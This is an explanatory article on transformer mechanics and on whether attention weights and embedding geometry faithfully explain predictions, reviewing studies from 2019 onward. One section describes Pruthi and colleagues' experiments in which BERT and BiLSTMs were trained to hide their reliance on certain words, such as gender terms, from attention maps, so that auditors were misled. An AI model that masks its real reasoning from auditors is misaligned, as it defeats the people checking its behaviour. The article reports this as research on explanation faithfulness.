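# Attention patterns and embedding geometry as ways to explain what transformers do

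## How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a row of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and repeatedly updates each vector with information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented the design as a system for machine translation. It had two halves, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. The GPT models and many others since have kept only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only transformers". Given any stretch of text, such a model outputs only a probability for every possible next token. To produce a paragraph, a program picks one token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

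Anyone who has the model's files can inspect every number in this computation, but there are billions of them, and reading them would not explain why the model produced one word and not another. Researchers have therefore looked for intermediate results that a person can interpret. The two main candidates are the attention weights, which record how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one, and the arrangement of the vectors in space.

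### From text to vectors and back

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a browser tool that runs GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, and shows each stage of its computation. In one example, the model's tokenizer splits the phrase "Data visualization empowers" into four tokens, "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". It splits "empowers" in two because it has a fixed vocabulary and builds the words it lacks from shorter pieces.

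The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix W_E, which has one row, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. The token "powers" gets the same embedding in every text. Attention on its own doesn't account for word order, so the model also needs position information. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the embedding, while many newer models take the vectors that attention compares and rotate each one by an angle that depends on its position.

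From here on, each of the four positions carries one vector through the whole network. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adopts the same description. The state of the stream at one position after a given layer is a hidden vector. Embeddings and hidden vectors are points in the same embedding space, which has 512 dimensions in the original transformer and tens of thousands in some large models.

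What an early layer adds to the residual stream stays available to every later layer, unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get exactly the same predictions. There is therefore little reason to expect any single coordinate of a hidden vector to stand for anything, so researchers study directions, angles and distances instead.

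Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (2,048 in the original transformer, compared with 512 in the stream), passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to picture this: each column of the first matrix detects a pattern, and the matching row of the second matrix is what the MLP adds to the stream when that pattern is present. Current models normalise the vector before each part. The standard method is to subtract the vector's mean, divide by its standard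 deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden vector at the final position, "powers", by the unembedding matrix W_U to get one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. A user can set a temperature, and the program divides the logits by it before applying softmax. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. In one display from Cho and colleagues' tool, "visualize" has a probability of 73.27% at a temperature of 0.5, "create" 15.69% and "see" 6.55%. At a high temperature, their probabilities are 22.26%, 20.61% and 19.73%.

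A transformer uses context only through attention. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". At "powers", it could not use the fact that "em" came before or that the phrase concerns data.

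Every part of the network adds to the stream, and unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so the final logits split into a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write this sum with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. A researcher can then read off how much a given head raised the logit of "visualize". The final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole sum, so the split is exact only if that number is held fixed. Each term also counts only a direct effect. If a head in layer 3 supplies something that an MLP in layer 9 uses, the resulting effect on the logits is counted in the MLP's term.

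### Inside an attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the hidden vector at each position by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value for that position. The names come from database search, which is a fair analogy. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at all the positions it may use, and retrieves values according to how well their keys match the query.

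The head compares a query and a key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head divides it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in the query, to get the attention score for that pair of positions. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the coordinates of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so without the division, a large d would tend to produce large scores. The softmax would then put nearly all its weight on one position, and training would stall because small changes to the matrices would hardly alter the result.

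A softmax over the scores gives the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Before it, the head sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that those positions get a weight of exactly zero. This is causal masking, and it keeps the model from using the very tokens it has to predict. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights. With queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

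softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

and a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix W_O, brings the result back to the width of the residual stream.

The original transformer had eight heads per layer, so one position could draw on several others for different purposes at once. Each head used queries of 64 coordinates. Vaswani and colleagues described joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the products. The second method is slower to run but much better for analysis because it lets researchers study each head by itself.

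### Where a head attends and what it copies

Let xᵢ be the row vector at the current position and xⱼ the row vector at an earlier one. The attention score for this pair is xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ/√d. The query and key matrices occur only as the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. This product determines where the head attends. If position j receives weight aᵢⱼ, it sends aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O to position i. The value and output matrices also occur only as a product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

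Tokenizers usually attach the space before a word to the word itself, so " Ralph" in mid-sentence may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads in small models that handle this case. At "R", the QK circuit gives a high score to an earlier " Ralph", and the OV circuit turns " Ralph" into a higher logit for "alph". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes simpler heads that attend to the previous token and record at the current position what it was. A head of this type would record "em" at "powers", which would let later layers treat "powers" as the end of "empowers".

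The separation also produces errors that are hard to understand without looking inside the model. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" raises the logits for "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the OV circuit gets no information about the attending position, so the head must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues report that such bugs are frequent in the one-layer models they analysed.

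"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" justifies treating the circuits separately with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to store all the attention weights, then run again with those weights held fixed. In a model that has only attention layers (and setting normalisation aside), the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in computing the attention weights. The separation is exact within one head on one input. In a deeper model the two circuits interact across layers, because what an early head copies into the stream becomes part of the vectors from which later heads compute their queries and keys.

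### A head worked by hand

Suppose a text has three tokens, A, B and C, and an attention head operates at the position of C in a model whose residual stream has only two dimensions. The head's scores for the three tokens, already divided by √d, are 2, 1 and 0. Its OV circuit has turned the vectors at the three positions into (0.1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the transformed values below. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives the weights.

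| Token | Score | Weight | Transformed value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.067, 0) |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 0) | (0.489, 0) |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.090) |
| Output | | 1 | | (0.556, 0.090) |

The head adds (0.556, 0.090) to the residual stream at C. If this were the last layer and a candidate word's column of W_U were (1, 0), the head would raise that word's logit by 0.556. Token A has two thirds of the attention weight but contributes only 0.067 of that increase, while token B contributes the remaining 0.489.

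Either circuit can change the output on its own. Swapping the scores of A and B changes the output to (1.355, 0.090) without changing the transformed values. With the original scores, setting B's transformed value to (0, 0) changes the output to (0.067, 0.090), but a picture of the attention weights would not change.

### What counts as an explanation

The complete arithmetic fully accounts for an output, but it is too long for anyone to use. A usable explanation has to leave things out, and it can be convincing without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together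 with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence in the forecast.

They also show why user feedback can't test whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Imagine a system that highlights words in the input and claims that they drove the decision. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users will learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and will make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every explanation is false by construction. Experts can't judge faithfulness by eye either, because if they already knew how the model reached its answer, they wouldn't need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their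 Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up, calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

There is less agreement on what should replace human judgement. Highlighting a word implies that it mattered, which one can test, for example, by deleting the word and running the model again. But such tests rest on their own assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) their results can differ across tasks and models, so validating faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expected any method to fail somewhere, since every explanation is an approximation. They called for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or even single inputs, rather than labelling a method faithful or unfaithful. That standard seems right for explanations based on attention and embedding geometry too.

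Attention patterns and embedding geometry are both easy to interpret hastily. With attention, the hasty interpretation is that weights measure importance: if the head at "powers" gives most of its weight to "visualization", then "visualization" is why the model predicted what it did. This interpretation is appealing because the weights are positive, add up to one, and can be shown as a heat map over the text. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models", but other researchers were disputing this by 2019.

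The second approach interprets distance and direction in embedding space as meaning. On this view, the model treats two words as similar if their vectors lie close together, and a direction that separates plural nouns from singular ones represents number. The idea is attractive because the network computes with dot products, which depend on lengths and angles. However, each head uses only a small part of the space. In the original transformer, each head's W_K maps 512 coordinates to 64, so a hidden vector can move in at least 448 independent directions without changing its key. Two vectors can therefore lie far apart and still have the same key, in which case the head gives them the same attention score for any given query.

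## Tests of attention weights as explanations

In 2019, several research groups tested whether attention weights measure importance. Most of their models were recurrent text classifiers rather than transformers. In these classifiers, an encoder turns each word into a hidden vector, a single attention layer computes a weighted average of the hidden vectors, and an output layer computes the prediction from that average. The usual encoder was a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), which reads the text word by word in both directions, so the hidden vector at one word can contain information about any of the others.

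These classifiers are easier to test than a transformer because they produce one set of weights per text, instead of one for every head, layer and position, and have no residual stream through which information could bypass the attention layer. If an attention map can show which words mattered, it should do so here.

### Agreement with other measures, and different weights for the same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a model's output, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should not produce the same output. They trained models to classify film reviews, news, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a passage, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

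To test the first demand, they used two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure estimates how much a small change to the word's input would change the output if the attention weights were held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is deleted and the model is run again. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by each measure, then used Kendall's τ to compare the attention ranking with each of the other two. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

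With a BiLSTM encoder, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08, for newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, to 0.47, for discharge summaries that the model checked for a diabetes diagnosis. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.47 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 74 in 100 pairs of words, and a τ of 0.08 means that they agree on about 54, which is little better than chance. The leave-one-out results were similar, ranging from 0.05 to 0.44. Jain and Wallace then replaced the BiLSTM with a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately, and the mean τ with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

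They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the difference. The attention layer weights hidden vectors, but a heat map displays those weights on words. When the encoder has mixed information from other words into each vector, a large weight at "waste" in a film review may not reflect the word "waste" itself.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including pairs of unimportant words whose order may be noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this weakness but argued that noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which on most datasets agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either. They left open the possibility that attention correctly identifies the few most important words and gets only the rest wrong.

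To test the second demand, they first kept a text's hidden vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times. Many outputs barely changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. In one negative film review, where the original attention map highlighted "waste", the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.

For each text, they then used an optimiser to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69. For many texts, the search came close to that maximum. In the same film review, it found weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction practically unchanged.

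The arithmetic of the output layer makes this less surprising. In a two-way classifier, the layer reduces the weighted average of the hidden vectors to a single number. Reducing each hidden vector to a number first and then averaging with the same weights gives the same result. Suppose the hidden vectors for three words reduce to −4, −5 and −4.5. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is −4.15, which the output function turns into a probability of 0.016. Swapping the first two weights gives −4.85 and a probability of 0.008. The heat map highlights a different word, but the output has moved by less than 0.01. If the numbers were −6, 2 and 2, the same swap would raise the probability from 0.012 to 0.77.

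In the diabetes data, Jain and Wallace found that a few words identify the patients who have the disease, and that moving attention away from those words changed the prediction a lot. They regarded this as an exception.

### Erasing what a model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test that ignored the encoder and checked only whether the weights rank the hidden vectors correctly. To erase a hidden vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and ran the output layer again. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings in reviews, with five or ten possible answers. Some applied attention to all the words of a text, others to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences.

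Serrano and Smith first compared the vector with the highest weight to one chosen at random. Erasing the top vector usually changed the output more, and where it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. This is some support for treating attention weights as a measure of importance. But even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero, and in the great majority of texts erasing the top vector did not change the model's decision. They suggest that the evidence is often spread across the text. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

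They therefore erased whole sets of vectors, starting from the top of a ranking and continuing until the decision changed. The better the ranking, the fewer erasures this should take. Ranking by attention often took fewer erasures than a random order, but ranking by gradient (here, how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each attention weight) took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order took fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order took fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

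The encoder made a large difference here too. When Serrano and Smith removed it, so that attention applied directly to word embeddings, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Among the models with attention over all the words, decisions also changed after fewer erasures with encoders that mix only neighbouring words than with recurrent ones. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion, because a decision should survive many erasures if the encoder has copied the evidence into many hidden vectors.

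Serrano and Smith point out that their method would not transfer directly to a language model. Erasing attention weights rarely changes a classifier's output by chance when there are only five possible answers, but with tens of thousands of possible next tokens, almost any erasure might change which token ranks first.

### Weights that a trained model produces

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed the experiments with alternative weights. They objected that attention weights are computed by a trained component, and that the other layers learned alongside it. Jain and Wallace had removed that component and chosen new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any single model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without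 being the only one. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and many different weightings of 179 vectors can produce the same single number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The simplest was to retrain the BiLSTM with all attention weights fixed at the same value. If this uniform model does as well as the original, the task doesn't need attention, and there is little point in asking what the attention explains. On the IMDb film reviews, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.902 with learned weights and 0.879 with uniform ones. On two news datasets, uniform weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, and they dropped both datasets from the rest of their study.

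Jain and Wallace found their lowest correlation on one of the two, the hockey and baseball data, where attention had almost no role. On the other four datasets, their mean correlations with gradients were still modest, between 0.37 and 0.47.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from this alone. The weights varied little for short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They varied widely for records of patients without diabetes, so finding another set of weights for those records is weak evidence against attention as an explanation.

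In the third test, they addressed their own objection by training one complete model per dataset to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. On all four datasets, the new models had F1 scores about as good as the original's, and the average distance between the two sets of weights was more than 0.4, out of a possible 0.69. A trained model can therefore produce alternative weights of the kind Jain and Wallace described. But for a comparable change in output, these weights were much closer to the original's than those found by searching separately for each text.

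The last test used a diagnostic model, which processes each word separately and combines the words using weights that the researchers impose. Weights that pick out informative words should help this simple model perform better. The table gives the F1 scores for the diagnostic model and the BiLSTM.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
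| BiLSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Diagnostic, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Diagnostic, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Diagnostic, taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Diagnostic, taken from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The diagnostic model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversarial weights were much worse than the BiLSTM's on three of the datasets, and on SST and IMDb they were worse than uniform weights. On Anemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute anemia, they worked about as well as the BiLSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the unbalanced data and a handful of telltale words, which kept the adversarial weights closer to the BiLSTM's.

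IMDb provides better evidence than Diabetes, although the Diabetes result, 0.753 against 0.503, looks like the strongest in the table. The adversarial model for Diabetes had an F1 score of only 0.690, so it did not imitate the original successfully. The adversarial model for IMDb scored 0.905, as good as the original, and its weights were still nearly useless to the diagnostic model.

The diagnostic shows that the learned weights highlight words that help predict the label, which Wiegreffe and Pinter describe as a kind of importance that doesn't depend on the model. But a faithful explanation has to be about one particular model. An attention map could highlight all the right sentiment words and pass this test even if the BiLSTM had already spread their content over the whole review and would have given the same answer with any other weights.

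### Models that attend elsewhere

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to keep their attention off chosen words while still using those words. The models compute the resulting attention weights themselves, unlike Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. The team also tested BERT, a Google transformer that reads a whole text at once and is widely used for classification.

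In one task, each text was a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the model had to decide whether the review was positive. Without the review, BERT was right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. With it, an ordinary BERT was right 90.8% of the time and put 59% of its attention on the review, averaged over heads. The manipulated BERT put less than 0.001% of its attention on the review and was still right 90.6% of the time. An auditor looking at its attention map would conclude that it based its answers on the Wikipedia sentence. Smaller models lost more accuracy when manipulated, with a BiLSTM falling from 76.9% to about 61%.

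Another task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data that Pruthi and colleagues had altered to make gender a strong clue. They showed three graduate students the attention maps of three BiLSTMs, all about 96% accurate, and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention. They also rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 out of 4 against 3.00. Maps made by Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method scored 1.00, because they tended to put all the attention on one uninformative word. Three participants are too few to estimate how often people would be deceived, but the accuracy figures don't depend on the participants.

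Pruthi and colleagues traced how the simpler models did this. On a task that required pronouns, they set the BiLSTM's attention to the pronouns to exactly zero after training, and it still classified more than 99% of texts correctly, evidently because the neighbouring hidden vectors contained the information. The same change reduced accuracy to about 50% in a model without an encoder, which cannot pass information between words in this way. Training had lengthened the pronouns' embeddings in that model, so they contributed enough to the average even with tiny attention weights.

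These results show that a regulator who receives an attention map from a company cannot infer that the model ignores gender just because gender words have low weights. They don't show that ordinary training produces misleading maps, because the manipulation was deliberate.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In their survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), Bibal, Cardon and colleagues identify uniqueness as a strong point of disagreement between the two original papers. Jain and Wallace's position implies that only one set of weights, or a few similar ones, can explain a given output. This seems too strong as a general rule. If either of two words would be enough for a negative classification, an attention map that highlights one of them is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace grant this, though they would prefer a map that shows every such word.

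However, a heat map usually suggests the stronger claim that the output depended on the highlighted places. Shuffling the weights tests that claim directly. If the output stays the same, it did not depend on where the attention went, at least for that text. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that no trained model would produce the shuffled weights is weaker here. It would be serious if shuffling had changed the predictions, because unnatural values could well disrupt a network's output simply by being unnatural. It is harder to see why they would leave the predictions unchanged.

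Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite definitions that require only a plausible account of a decision, and under those definitions the existence of other accounts is no objection. But testing whether an account is plausible requires asking people, which, as they note, neither they nor Jain and Wallace had done. They also concede that adversarial weights exist for some tasks and should give pause to researchers who want a faithful explanation. Students found Pruthi and colleagues' maps of the biographies convincing even though the maps were misleading, which shows that plausibility is not enough for an audit.

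The other demand, that attention should agree with gradients and similar measures, at first seemed uncontroversial. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and others later compared several established explanation methods, found only slight agreement among them, and concluded that agreement is a poor criterion. If the methods disagree with each other, a low correlation between attention and one of them could come from a flaw in that method. That weakens Jain and Wallace's first result without overturning it, since the two measures they used agreed fairly well with each other. Serrano and Smith also reached a similar conclusion by erasure, without assuming that gradients were correct. They used the gradient ranking only to find smaller sets of vectors that changed the decision, then checked those sets by erasing them.

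Later work gives some support to attention weights as explanations in recurrent models. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated the mutual information between hidden vectors and the output, which measures how much knowing one tells about the other. In BiLSTMs that compute scores with a small neural network ("additive" attention), vectors with higher weights tended to share more information with the output. They pooled the top-ranked vectors of all texts, then the second-ranked ones, and so on, so the result is about averages and doesn't establish that the attention map of any single text is right. The order of the weights was also unreliable when the weights were close together, and scores based on a dot product did less well than additive ones. Transformers use dot products, although the version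 in these classifiers had no separate queries and keys.

The critics were right that attention maps in recurrent classifiers do not reliably show which words an output depended on. This is probably mainly because the encoder mixes information from different words. Learned weights still contain real information about which words matter for the task, as the defenders argued. Jain and Wallace found alternative weights easily in large part because they used tasks that barely needed attention and could choose weights separately for each text.

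### What carries over to transformers

The mixing problem also affects transformers, because an attention weight in layer 10, for example, applies to a vector that already contains information from the surrounding tokens, as a BiLSTM's hidden states do. Pruthi and colleagues' experiments with BERT are direct evidence that a transformer's attention map can be misleading.

The finding that attention hardly matters in recurrent text classifiers does not carry over to transformers. A BiLSTM moves information between words before its attention layer, whereas a transformer moves it only through attention. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Vashishth and others in which altering the weights did little harm when a recurrent model classified a single text, but considerably degraded performance in translation, in comparing two sentences and in networks built on self-attention, which transformers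 use. Pruthi and colleagues saw a similar effect in a recurrent translation system, which scored 24.4 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) with learned attention and 18.5 with uniform attention.

Transformers also add a difficulty that did not arise in the early studies. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each position has 144 sets of weights. Anyone who wants a single map has to choose a head or take an average, and justify the choice. Bibal and colleagues found few studies in the debate that dealt with multiple heads. Those they discuss mostly describe what heads attend to in general, such as the object of a verb, and so do not explain a particular output.

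Grimsley and others argued in 2020 that attention weights cannot provide causal explanations even in principle, because a causal explanation requires being able to change one thing while holding the rest constant, and nobody can do this with attention in a deep network. This argument seems too strong. Jain and Wallace held the hidden vectors constant and changed only the weights. In a transformer, changing the weights in an early layer alters everything after it, but a researcher can still measure the total effect of the change, or restore the later values one at a time.

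Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argued for using input attribution methods instead of attention to find which input words mattered most for a prediction. They observed that most people who use attention as an explanation want to know this, and that they are usually developers, who need a faithful answer. Input attribution methods are designed for this purpose and score words by gradients, by propagating relevance backwards or by removing words. They generally take account of the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Researchers who were already using gradients to judge attention could have used the gradients themselves as explanations, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

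Bibal and colleagues reply that models learn attention anyway, so it would be useful if attention could serve as an explanation without extra tools. They add that the debate has led to methods for making attention more faithful. One such method trains a recurrent model (an LSTM) to keep its hidden vectors distinct. Erasing highly weighted vectors then changes the model's decisions more readily.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that attribution methods have problems too. Deleting a word creates a text unlike those the model learned from, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the word was important. Some methods give unreliable results. A list of scores, one per word, also doesn't show how the words combined. Bastings and Filippova still think it is worthwhile to study what attention does inside a model, but they object to using its weights as importance scores.

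In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya examined this question in models that generate text in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They started from the hypothesis that function words (articles, prepositions and, in their usage, punctuation marks) help a model keep track of context. If this depends on the attention these words receive, increasing it should help. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function word, in every head and layer. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, but it also increases the softmax denominator, so the attention weight rises by a smaller factor. At the highest setting, the mean weight on function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, both openly available models from Meta.

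GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA got worse, by 5 points in one setting. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it.

The evidence for this is thin. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and both LLaMA results come from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but the most important results are at distances of 40 to 90. They report the effects in points of "degradation", which they formally define only for attention weights, so it is unclear what change in the models' predictions the figures measure. Wiegreffe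 and Pinter's objection also applies, because the models never learned to work with the added constant.

A second experiment in the same paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. Dangal and Shakya tested whether models whose attention declines more steeply with distance are worse at recalling a name from earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials and the smaller LLaMA did so in 58.5%. By the paper's measurements, OPT's attention also declines less than LLaMA's, so the model that keeps more of its attention at long range recalls the name better. This is what attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya present it as the reverse. Two models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

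They also suggest that function words contribute through their hidden vectors rather than through the attention they receive. But in a transformer, a hidden vector affects later positions only if some head attends to it, so the first route depends on the second. Their intervention raised attention to all function words in all heads at once, so it could not show whether a particular head needs to attend to a particular comma.

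## Why a large attention weight can contribute little

In the three-token example, A has most of the weight but contributes far less than B to the candidate word's logit, because A's transformed value vector is short. This is one of five reasons a large weight may contribute little, and researchers have measured all five in trained models.

### Short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a position's contribution by the length of the vector it sends, rather than by its attention weight alone. This length is ‖*a* f(x)‖, where *a* is the attention weight and f(x) is the transformed value. They ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens per pair, and found that the transformed values within a head differ considerably in length. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of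 the mean. In the head with the most variation, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

For some tokens, larger attention weights tend to come with shorter transformed values, so the two tend to cancel. BERT's input contains a separator token after each paragraph, and many heads give separators very large weights. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed value was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the special token at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The special tokens and punctuation dominate many layers when judged by weight but contribute little when judged by length.

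This supports a suggestion by Clark and others in 2019, who noticed that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions. They proposed that a head attends to the separator when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Because the separator's vector is short, such a head can put most of its weight there and still add almost nothing.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words have short transformed value vectors. A word's frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through the OV circuit, which an attention map does not show.

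Translation offers an independent check, because human annotators can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest weighted length. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using lengths, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard word-alignment program. The transformer figures come from the position where the English word enters the decoder. At the position where the decoder produces the word, the error rates rose to 47.7% using weights and 41.4% using lengths.

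A vector's effect on a word's logit also depends on its direction. In the three-token example, C sends a longer vector than A (0.090 versus 0.067) but adds nothing to the candidate word's logit, because its vector is perpendicular to that word's column of W_U. Two long vectors can also cancel if they point in opposite directions. Length is a better measure than weight of how much a position sends, but it does not show whether the vector affects a particular word's logit.

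### Attention sinks

BERT's separators are an example of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist even when the input is random tokens, so the cause cannot be anything in the text.

The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Suppose a head copies the object of a verb, and the current position has no relevant verb. If all its scores are equal over 100 tokens, each token gets a weight of 0.01 and the head adds the average of 100 unrelated vectors to the stream. To add almost nothing, it has to put nearly all its weight on a token whose transformed value is close to zero. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this account,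 in which sinks absorb surplus attention, to Xiao and others (2023) and Gu and others (2024), among others. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Gu and others describe a sink as a bias in the keys that carries no information, meaning that the sink's key raises its score regardless of content.

Sinks usually occur with massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates of a hidden vector that are several orders of magnitude larger than typical ones. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* found that in Meta's open model Llama 2 7B, attention to the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps around layer 2, just as the length of that token's vector jumps. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* likewise found that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer.

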